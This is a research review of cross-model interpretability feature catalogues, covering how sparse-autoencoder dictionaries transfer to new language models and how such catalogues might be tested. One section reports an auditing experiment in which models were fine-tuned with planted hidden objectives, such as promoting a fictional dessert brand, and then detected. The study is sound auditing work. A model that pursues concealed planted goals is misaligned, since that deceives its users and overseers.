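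Some skills may come late because they have prerequisites, so a shared learning order doesn't show that frequency causes it. Liu and colleagues built 38 of the tasks by combining simpler ones, such as changing "write" to "WRITING", and models mostly learned these after their components. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a domino model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. It implies that errors fall at the same rate with more parameters as with more training steps. This seems closer to published results than the frequency model's prediction that errors fall faster with parameters, though neither model fits every case.

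*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on size, covering ten language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its autoencoders learn how long each feature tends to persist across tokens. Larger models had longer-lasting features, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between model size and median persistence. This isn't the most obvious prediction of the frequency hypothesis, because a feature that follows a document's topic is active on many tokens and isn't necessarily rare. Such features may need more capacity, whereas Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill needs the same amount.

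All ten dictionaries had 16,384 latents, which makes the comparison fairer, because Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain about as many broad features as smaller ones and more narrow ones, even when the model stays the same. But a fixed-size dictionary could also leave out the rare features that only the larger model has. People compiling a catalogue can reasonably predict that a larger model will keep the common features and add rarer and longer-lasting ones, but they can't yet predict which ones. Researchers could test this by training dictionaries of several sizes on a small and a large model that share the same training text, then checking whether the features found only in the large model are the ones that would help least often.

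### Grouping by training conditions

These experiments suggest that a catalogue should also group features by the training conditions that produce them. An entry for last digits could record that the feature forms in Transformers and Mamba-2 models trained on ordinary text, but not in LSTMs without residual connections. Someone with a new model could compare its published training details with these conditions to predict, before running it, whether it has the feature. This would also work for models trained from scratch, which have no parent to copy predictions from. The models wouldn't need to share any training text, as long as their texts had similar statistics.

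Biologists can make the same kind of prediction about organisms in similar environments, such as sharks and dolphins. If we know only that a plant grows in a desert, we can guess that it saves water, but not how. Training conditions are likewise a better guide to which features a model has than to where it stores them. A new model will probably arrange the months in a circle, but Wilam's results suggest that it's hard to guess in which layer.

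Convergence may be easier for AI models than for plants, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while a plant lineage that moves into a desert keeps most of the body plan it evolved elsewhere. Researchers can also retrain a model with one condition changed, which biologists can rarely do with evolution.

The rule depends on information that developers often keep private, especially about training data. It's also hard to tell which conditions matter, because most large language models are Transformers that learn to predict human-written text. A feature they all share might depend on the architecture, the objective, the text, or some combination. If the catalogue recorded the wrong cause, its prediction could fail for the first model that differed in one of these. Bosch and colleagues recommend studying models with more unusual data, designs and objectives to separate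 the causes.

The controlled experiments also mostly involve numbers, months and code, where researchers can define exactly what a model should represent. Deception and sycophancy have no equally exact definitions, so it's harder to test which training conditions produce those features.

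## Which grouping predicts features in models left out of the catalogue

Researchers can test whether a catalogue predicts anything by building it from some models and checking it on others. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025. They all group features by when they activate and run the new model before making any claim about it. The results are good evidence of how far a catalogue can transfer to a model that someone can run, but weak evidence about whether lineage or training conditions alone can predict a model's features.

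### Attaching a new model to a finished dictionary

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE, the method they compared with crosscoders and universal SAEs, so that people could add models to it later. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of 32,768 latents. For each stretch of text, the models vote on which 128 latents to activate. If aₘ is the list of scores from model m, the winners are the latents with the highest totals in

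Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Suppose models P and Q score three latents and only one can fire. P gives (30, 40, 0) and Q gives (0.4, 0, 0.3). Adding the raw scores picks latent 2, which Q scores at 0. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length first gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), so latent 1 has the highest total, 1.4. When the researchers left out this step, Gemma alone supplied 93% of the vote.

The training loss also requires each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the latents, so that a user can later run one model without the rest. The dictionary had an average explained variance of 0.80 on the four models used to build it, compared with 0.83 for separate SAEs for each model.

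The researchers left out Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma in turn and built a dictionary from the other three. To attach the missing model, they froze everything belonging to the original three and trained only a new encoder and decoder. On average, the attached models reached 98% of the explained variance of dedicated SAEs, apparently ones given the same short training. Relative to fully trained dedicated SAEs, the figure is about 95%.

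They also attached three models to the four-model dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different design, reached 97% of its dedicated SAE's score. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat version of one of the original models, reached 100.6%, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, reached 101.0%. An attached encoder and decoder have the same form as a dedicated SAE, so a perfectly trained dedicated SAE would do at least as well, and scores above 100% don't mean that sharing improves a dictionary.

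Explained variance is a weak test of the catalogue because the attached model gets as many adjustable weights as a dedicated SAE would. It might therefore reconstruct its own activations well even if its latent 500 were unrelated to latent 500 in the other models. A better test is whether latent 500 fires on the same text in the new model as in the old ones. When latents were selected separately for each model on new text, the median correlation was 0.785 for the left-out models, the same as for models trained together. The best matches between separately trained dictionaries had a median correlation of only about 0.43. This is strong evidence that a new model can be trained to use an existing list of features.

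Having a close relative in the dictionary didn't obviously help Llama-Instruct. Its median correlation was 0.786, almost the same as for the left-out families, and its explained variance relative to a dedicated SAE was no better than Hunyuan's. But the method trains a fresh encoder and decoder for every new model, so it doesn't use the directions a fine-tuned model inherits from its parent. The parent may have helped slightly on latents for praise, negative emotion, hedging and hypothetical clauses. On all four, Llama-Instruct's highest correlation with any original model was above Hunyuan's, ranging from 0.86 to 0.99 compared with 0.79 to 0.98.

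### Labels transfer better than effects

The main reason to attach a model is to reuse the dictionary's labels. Ognev and colleagues generated labels for 100 latents and scored each label's clarity (how specific and unambiguous it was) in each of the four original models. Only 10.6% of the scores reached the threshold of 0.9. The rate for dedicated SAEs was 4.1% to 10.2%, so automatic labelling, rather than sharing a dictionary, is probably the cause of the low scores. About 17% of the shared labels reached 0.9 in at least one model, and these labels averaged 0.85 across all four. This average is somewhat inflated because it includes the models in which the labels reached the threshold.

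Better labels may transfer well between models. The researchers took 90 latents, most of which they had selected because they fired similarly across models, and labelled each latent four times, using examples from a different model each time. For 88 of the latents, all four labels described the same concept.

Predictions about effects were less reliable. Arad and colleagues devised scores for how well a latent reflects the input and how well it controls the output. The average correlation between two models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A correlation of 0.48 means that one model's output scores account for only about 23% of the variation in the other's.

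The researchers also amplified 280 latents in every model and compared the 30 tokens that each one promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, versus zero for mismatched latents. This understates the agreement because translations count as different tokens. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

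In steering tests with 12 labelled latents, those for broad topics such as religion or nutrition usually changed the text as expected in at least three of the four models. Latents for month names and citation years never did. The kind of label seems to predict whether steering will work, so a catalogue could use this pattern. However, all these tests of labels and effects used models from which the dictionary was built, so results could be worse for a model attached later.

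### Predicting one model's activations from others

A stricter test gives the new model no encoder. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then fitted only a linear decoder to a fifth. The latents' activations come entirely from running the original four models on the same text, so they have to predict the activations of a model that wasn't used to train the dictionary. The drawback is that anyone applying the dictionary to a new model must also run the original four.

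Wu and Che built one such dictionary, or atlas, without Mistral and another without Qwen. For each of these models, the table compares results from the atlas that left it out with results from the atlas that included it. The last two columns show how much the model's next-token loss rose when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

| Model | Explained variance, included | Explained variance, left out | Rise in loss, included | Rise in loss, left out |
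|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

When Mistral and Qwen were each left out of the atlas, their explained variance fell by a similar amount, but Qwen's predictions worsened far more. Wu and Che take this as a sign that many of Qwen's features are missing from the other four models. Missing features may explain part of the drop, but the encoder also receives a model's own activations only when that model is included in the atlas. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if all five models had exactly the same features.

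How strongly a model uses a latent can be measured by the length of the latent's decoder direction for that model. By this measure, the average cosine similarity between a left-out model's pattern of use and those of the original models was 0.71 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. Assuming that a new model relies on the same features as the others would therefore have worked much better for Mistral than for Qwen, though these scores aren't corrected for chance.

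Ognev and colleagues attached models to their own dictionary with only a decoder. This gave about 80% of a dedicated SAE's explained variance for Gemma and 88% for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 may have scored higher because its dictionary included an older Qwen model, but that dictionary also had four original models, compared with three in the one for Gemma.

Wu and Che also used their atlas to predict function in the left-out models. They found the latents that best separated refusals from compliant answers, then steered each left-out model along the corresponding directions. Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58%, and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, while neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. These results are better evidence about function than matching activations alone, but they cover only one behaviour.

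### What the shared features miss

An auditor may care most about the features that a catalogue doesn't contain. Wu and Che look for these by training a second dictionary on the residual, the part of the new model's activations that the atlas can't reconstruct. To test this method, they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

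A latent for the planted objective ranked first in every reported run when the residual latents were sorted by how much more they fired on the relevant conversations than on ordinary ones. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in a dedicated SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. Suppressing the main residual directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

The comparison probably favours the residual dictionary. In the dessert-brand test, more than half of its training positions came from conversations about the planted objective, which should make the objective easy to find. A residual feature may also be present in the other models, because the residual contains every error the linear decoder makes, including errors in reconstructing shared features. A large residual is a good reason to investigate a model, but the dictionary's latents have no labels,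 so someone still has to work out what they represent.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, separate shared and private features during training. A latent's code z passes through a learned gate g between 0 and 1, and the reconstruction for model i is

x̂ᵢ = D(g × z) + Dᵢ((1 − g) × z)

where D is a dictionary common to all the models and Dᵢ belongs to model i. If g is 0.9, the latent contributes mostly through the common dictionary.

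This system was trained on three image models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, and then extended to CLIP, which had been left out. The common dictionary stayed fixed, while CLIP got a linear adapter and a private dictionary. The common dictionary explained 48% to 50% of the variance in CLIP, about the same as for the original models, and the two dictionaries together explained 83%.

The total is suspiciously high, because the original models averaged only 0.60 and a standard SAE scored 0.71. If Zhu and Luo scored the reconstruction against the adapter's output, training could have improved the score by making that output easier to reconstruct. CLIP is also a fairly close test case because, like SigLIP, it learns by matching pictures with text. Shared training conditions could therefore explain some of the transfer.

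### Using a simpler map

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, fit a linear map between a new model's neurons and labelled latents from Gemma 2 2B, which avoids training a new dictionary. To fit the map, they run the same 500,000 text sequences through both models and record each neuron's and each latent's strongest activation in every sequence. Procrustes alignment worked best of the five methods they tried.

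A user can choose a labelled latent, such as one for chess, and rank the new model's neurons by how closely they align with it. In three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the top neurons for chess fired on chess commentary, and those for dreams fired on text about dreaming, sleep or hallucinations. The same map gives a direction for steering. These examples suggest that the method can find a concept in an unfamiliar model. But it ranks neurons even when the model lacks the concept, so a top-ranked neuron is not enough to show that the model has the feature.

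*One Adapter Pair per Model* describes a middle course in which four models learn a common space and a new model joins through one linear map into the space and one out of it. About 10,000 matched positions in unlabelled text are enough to fit the maps. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the common space and applied it to OLMo, which had contributed to neither. On the same text, OLMo shared about 24 of its 32 active latents with each original model, as many as the original models shared with each other.

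Classifiers trained on the original four models to recognise properties such as toxicity, sycophancy and refusal also worked on OLMo without any adjustment. Their average chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original models.

The methods differ mainly in how much they learn from the new model:

| Method | What it needs from the new model | What it can predict |
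|---|---|---|
| Ognev and colleagues | Activations on matched text, to train an encoder and decoder | Which labelled latents will fire on new text |
| Wu and Che | Activations on matched text, to fit a decoder | The model's activations, from other models' codes |
| Puri and colleagues | Activations on 500,000 sequences, to fit a linear map | Which neurons align with a labelled concept |
| *One Adapter Pair per Model* | Activations at about 10,000 positions, to fit two linear maps | Which shared latents and classifiers will respond |
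| Zhu and Luo | Activations on images, to train an adapter and private dictionary | The part of its activations that shared features explain |

### Whether these are predictions

All five methods first fit a map to the new model's activations. Researchers can test that map on new text or images, so the results aren't circular. A latent that fires on French in the training text should also fire on French sentences that weren't used to fit the map. But the methods use the model's responses to some inputs to predict its responses to others, and none predicts its features without activations from that model.

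Much of one model's activity can be predicted from another's without identifying any individual feature, so successful prediction does not always depend on having found the right features. Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's raw activations to another's, without a dictionary, and it explained 61% of the variance on average. Their shared dictionary explained 73% in the same comparison.

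Their other controls make it unlikely that the matches arose by chance. When they shuffled latents among others that fired about equally often, the correlation between models fell to about zero. But this changes only which latents are paired, so it doesn't test whether the matches depend on what the models learned. A harder control would attach a model with random weights. Its activations would still depend on the words in the text, so a new encoder might learn to fire the latent for "should" whenever that word appeared. If the median correlation for such a model were 0.6, most of the observed 0.785 could come from the text and the fitting process, whereas a median of 0.1 would make the case for shared learned features much stronger. Shuffling a trained model's weights within each layer would be a similar check that preserves their overall distribution.

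Before training its common space, *One Adapter Pair per Model* tested whether a linear map could match nine candidate models' activations with those of a Llama model. Given one text, the map had to identify the same text among 4,096 candidates. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four models. For the other five, including versions of Gemma and Mistral, it succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the paper excluded them. The strong results for OLMo therefore apply only to new models that pass this test.

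Failing the screen doesn't mean a model has unusual features. Ognev and colleagues attached a smaller Gemma model successfully, and Wu and Che had more success with Mistral than with Qwen, whose family passed the screen. Whether a model looks compatible seems to depend partly on the layer, the reference model and the kind of map.

The adapter researchers later attached ten more models, all from the same families as the original four, so a catalogue's makers couldn't use those successes to estimate how well it would work on a new family. Even within a family, reconstruction varied a lot. Qwen3-14B had an explained variance of only 0.59, although a smaller Qwen3 model had helped build the space. The researchers attributed OLMo's lower score to activations with too many dimensions to fit, and the same is probably true of Qwen3-14B.

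None of these methods can work from a model's family tree or training description alone. A test of whether either is enough could follow Yax and colleagues, who left out whole model families and then predicted their benchmark scores. To test lineage as a grouping rule, researchers would predict individual features instead of scores, using only a record of the new model's parents. To test training conditions, they would use only its published data, objective, architecture and size.

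### A small example with two lineages

A constructed example shows how much the result can depend on which models researchers leave out. Suppose models A1, A2 and A3 belong to one lineage, and B1, B2 and B3 to another. Of ten possible features, all six models have 1 to 6, only the A models have 7 and 8, and only the B models have 9 and 10.

The first test leaves out A1. A lineage rule copies the features of A2 and A3 and gets all ten predictions right. A pooled majority rule, which predicts a feature if more than half of the five remaining models have it, gets six right. It wrongly predicts that A1 lacks features 7 and 8, which only two of the five have, and that A1 has features 9 and 10, which three of the five have.

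Leaving out all three A models gives the lineage rule no relatives to copy, so it must use the B models, as the pooled majority does. Both rules then predict features 1 to 6 correctly and the other four incorrectly, which shows that the lineage rule's earlier perfect score depended on having a relative in the catalogue.

Two other rules serve as comparisons. One predicts that the new model has every feature in the catalogue. The other runs the new model and tests for each catalogued feature, and this example assumes that the tests make no errors.

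| Rule | A1 left out | All A models left out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the closest relatives | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Pooled majority | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Predict every catalogued feature | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Run the model and match activations | 10/10 | 8/10 |

Predicting that A1 has every catalogued feature scores 8/10 without using any information about A1, because each model has eight of the ten features. If all the A models are left out, even perfect matching misses features 7 and 8, because they aren't in the catalogue. Wu and Che's residual dictionary might reveal something uncatalogued, but the catalogue couldn't supply a label for it.

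The example favors lineage as much as possible because related models have identical features. If A2 and A3 had lost feature 7 during fine-tuning, predicting A1's features from theirs would get feature 7 wrong. A rule based on training conditions could beat both lineage and the pooled majority when all the A models are missing, but only if researchers knew which conditions produced features 7 to 10.

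### A test that a catalogue could fail

A useful test should hold out whole lineages. If researchers remove one Qwen model but keep its parent, they learn how well features persist after fine-tuning, not whether the catalogue works on an unfamiliar model. They should also remove models distilled from the held-out one. For example, they would have to remove DeepSeek's model built on Qwen3 when testing on either the Qwen or the DeepSeek lineage.

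Researchers can then test closer relatives separately and report how accuracy changes with distance, as biologists did when they removed genera, families and orders of bacteria. The number of independent lineages matters more than the number of models. If two rules were equally good, the one researchers had predicted to win would still beat the other in every lineage about 3% of the time with five lineages and 12.5% of the time with three.

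The score should also compare the catalogue with base rates. One suitable measure is

skill = 1 − Σ(p − y)² / Σ(b − y)²

Here y is 1 if the new model has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability the catalogue gives, and b is the base rate, the share of catalogued models that have the feature. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions only as good as the base rates score 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

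When A1 is left out, the base rates are 1 for the six common features, 0.4 for features 7 and 8, and 0.6 for features 9 and 10. Their total squared error is 1.44, all from the four features that differ between lineages. The lineage rule scores 1, while the pooled majority scores −1.78 because it makes four wrong predictions with full certainty. When every A model is left out, both rules score 0. Adding a hundred features that every model has wouldn't change any of these scores.

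Predictions of absence need their own score, because someone who predicts that a model has every feature will find all the ones it has but never correctly predict a missing one. The shared dictionaries are poorly suited to predicting absences because their training favours latents that every model uses. When Ognev and colleagues rechecked the latents that seemed specific to one model, they confirmed only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary. Before testing, researchers would also have to decide what counts as an absence. They could search several layers, using dictionaries trained from different seeds and plenty of relevant text, and mark a feature as unknown if the results disagreed.

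The test should also run in the other direction. Researchers could take a random sample of well-supported features from the new model and check how many the catalogue lists. Without this check, a catalogue could score well by listing only easy features and omitting the ones an auditor needs.

Registering predictions in advance would make selective reporting harder. Ognev and colleagues searched for latents from 13 groups of concepts, such as moral wrongdoing and distress, and reported only those that passed their checks. They showed that six of these latents fired on similar text in the attached models. This is useful evidence that some features transfer, but we can't use it to estimate what share would. A registered test would list every prediction, including those that failed, along with the matching threshold, the test text and any rule for excluding a model.

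Researchers could use newly released models to test the grouping rules. Before running a new model, they could publish one set of predictions based on its lineage and another based on its training description. After recording its activations, they could add predictions from activation matching, then test the effects of features on which the rules disagree. Scoring each stage separately would show how much each kind of information improves the predictions. If a model's developer disclosed too little for the first stage, researchers should record a missing prediction rather than leave the model out.
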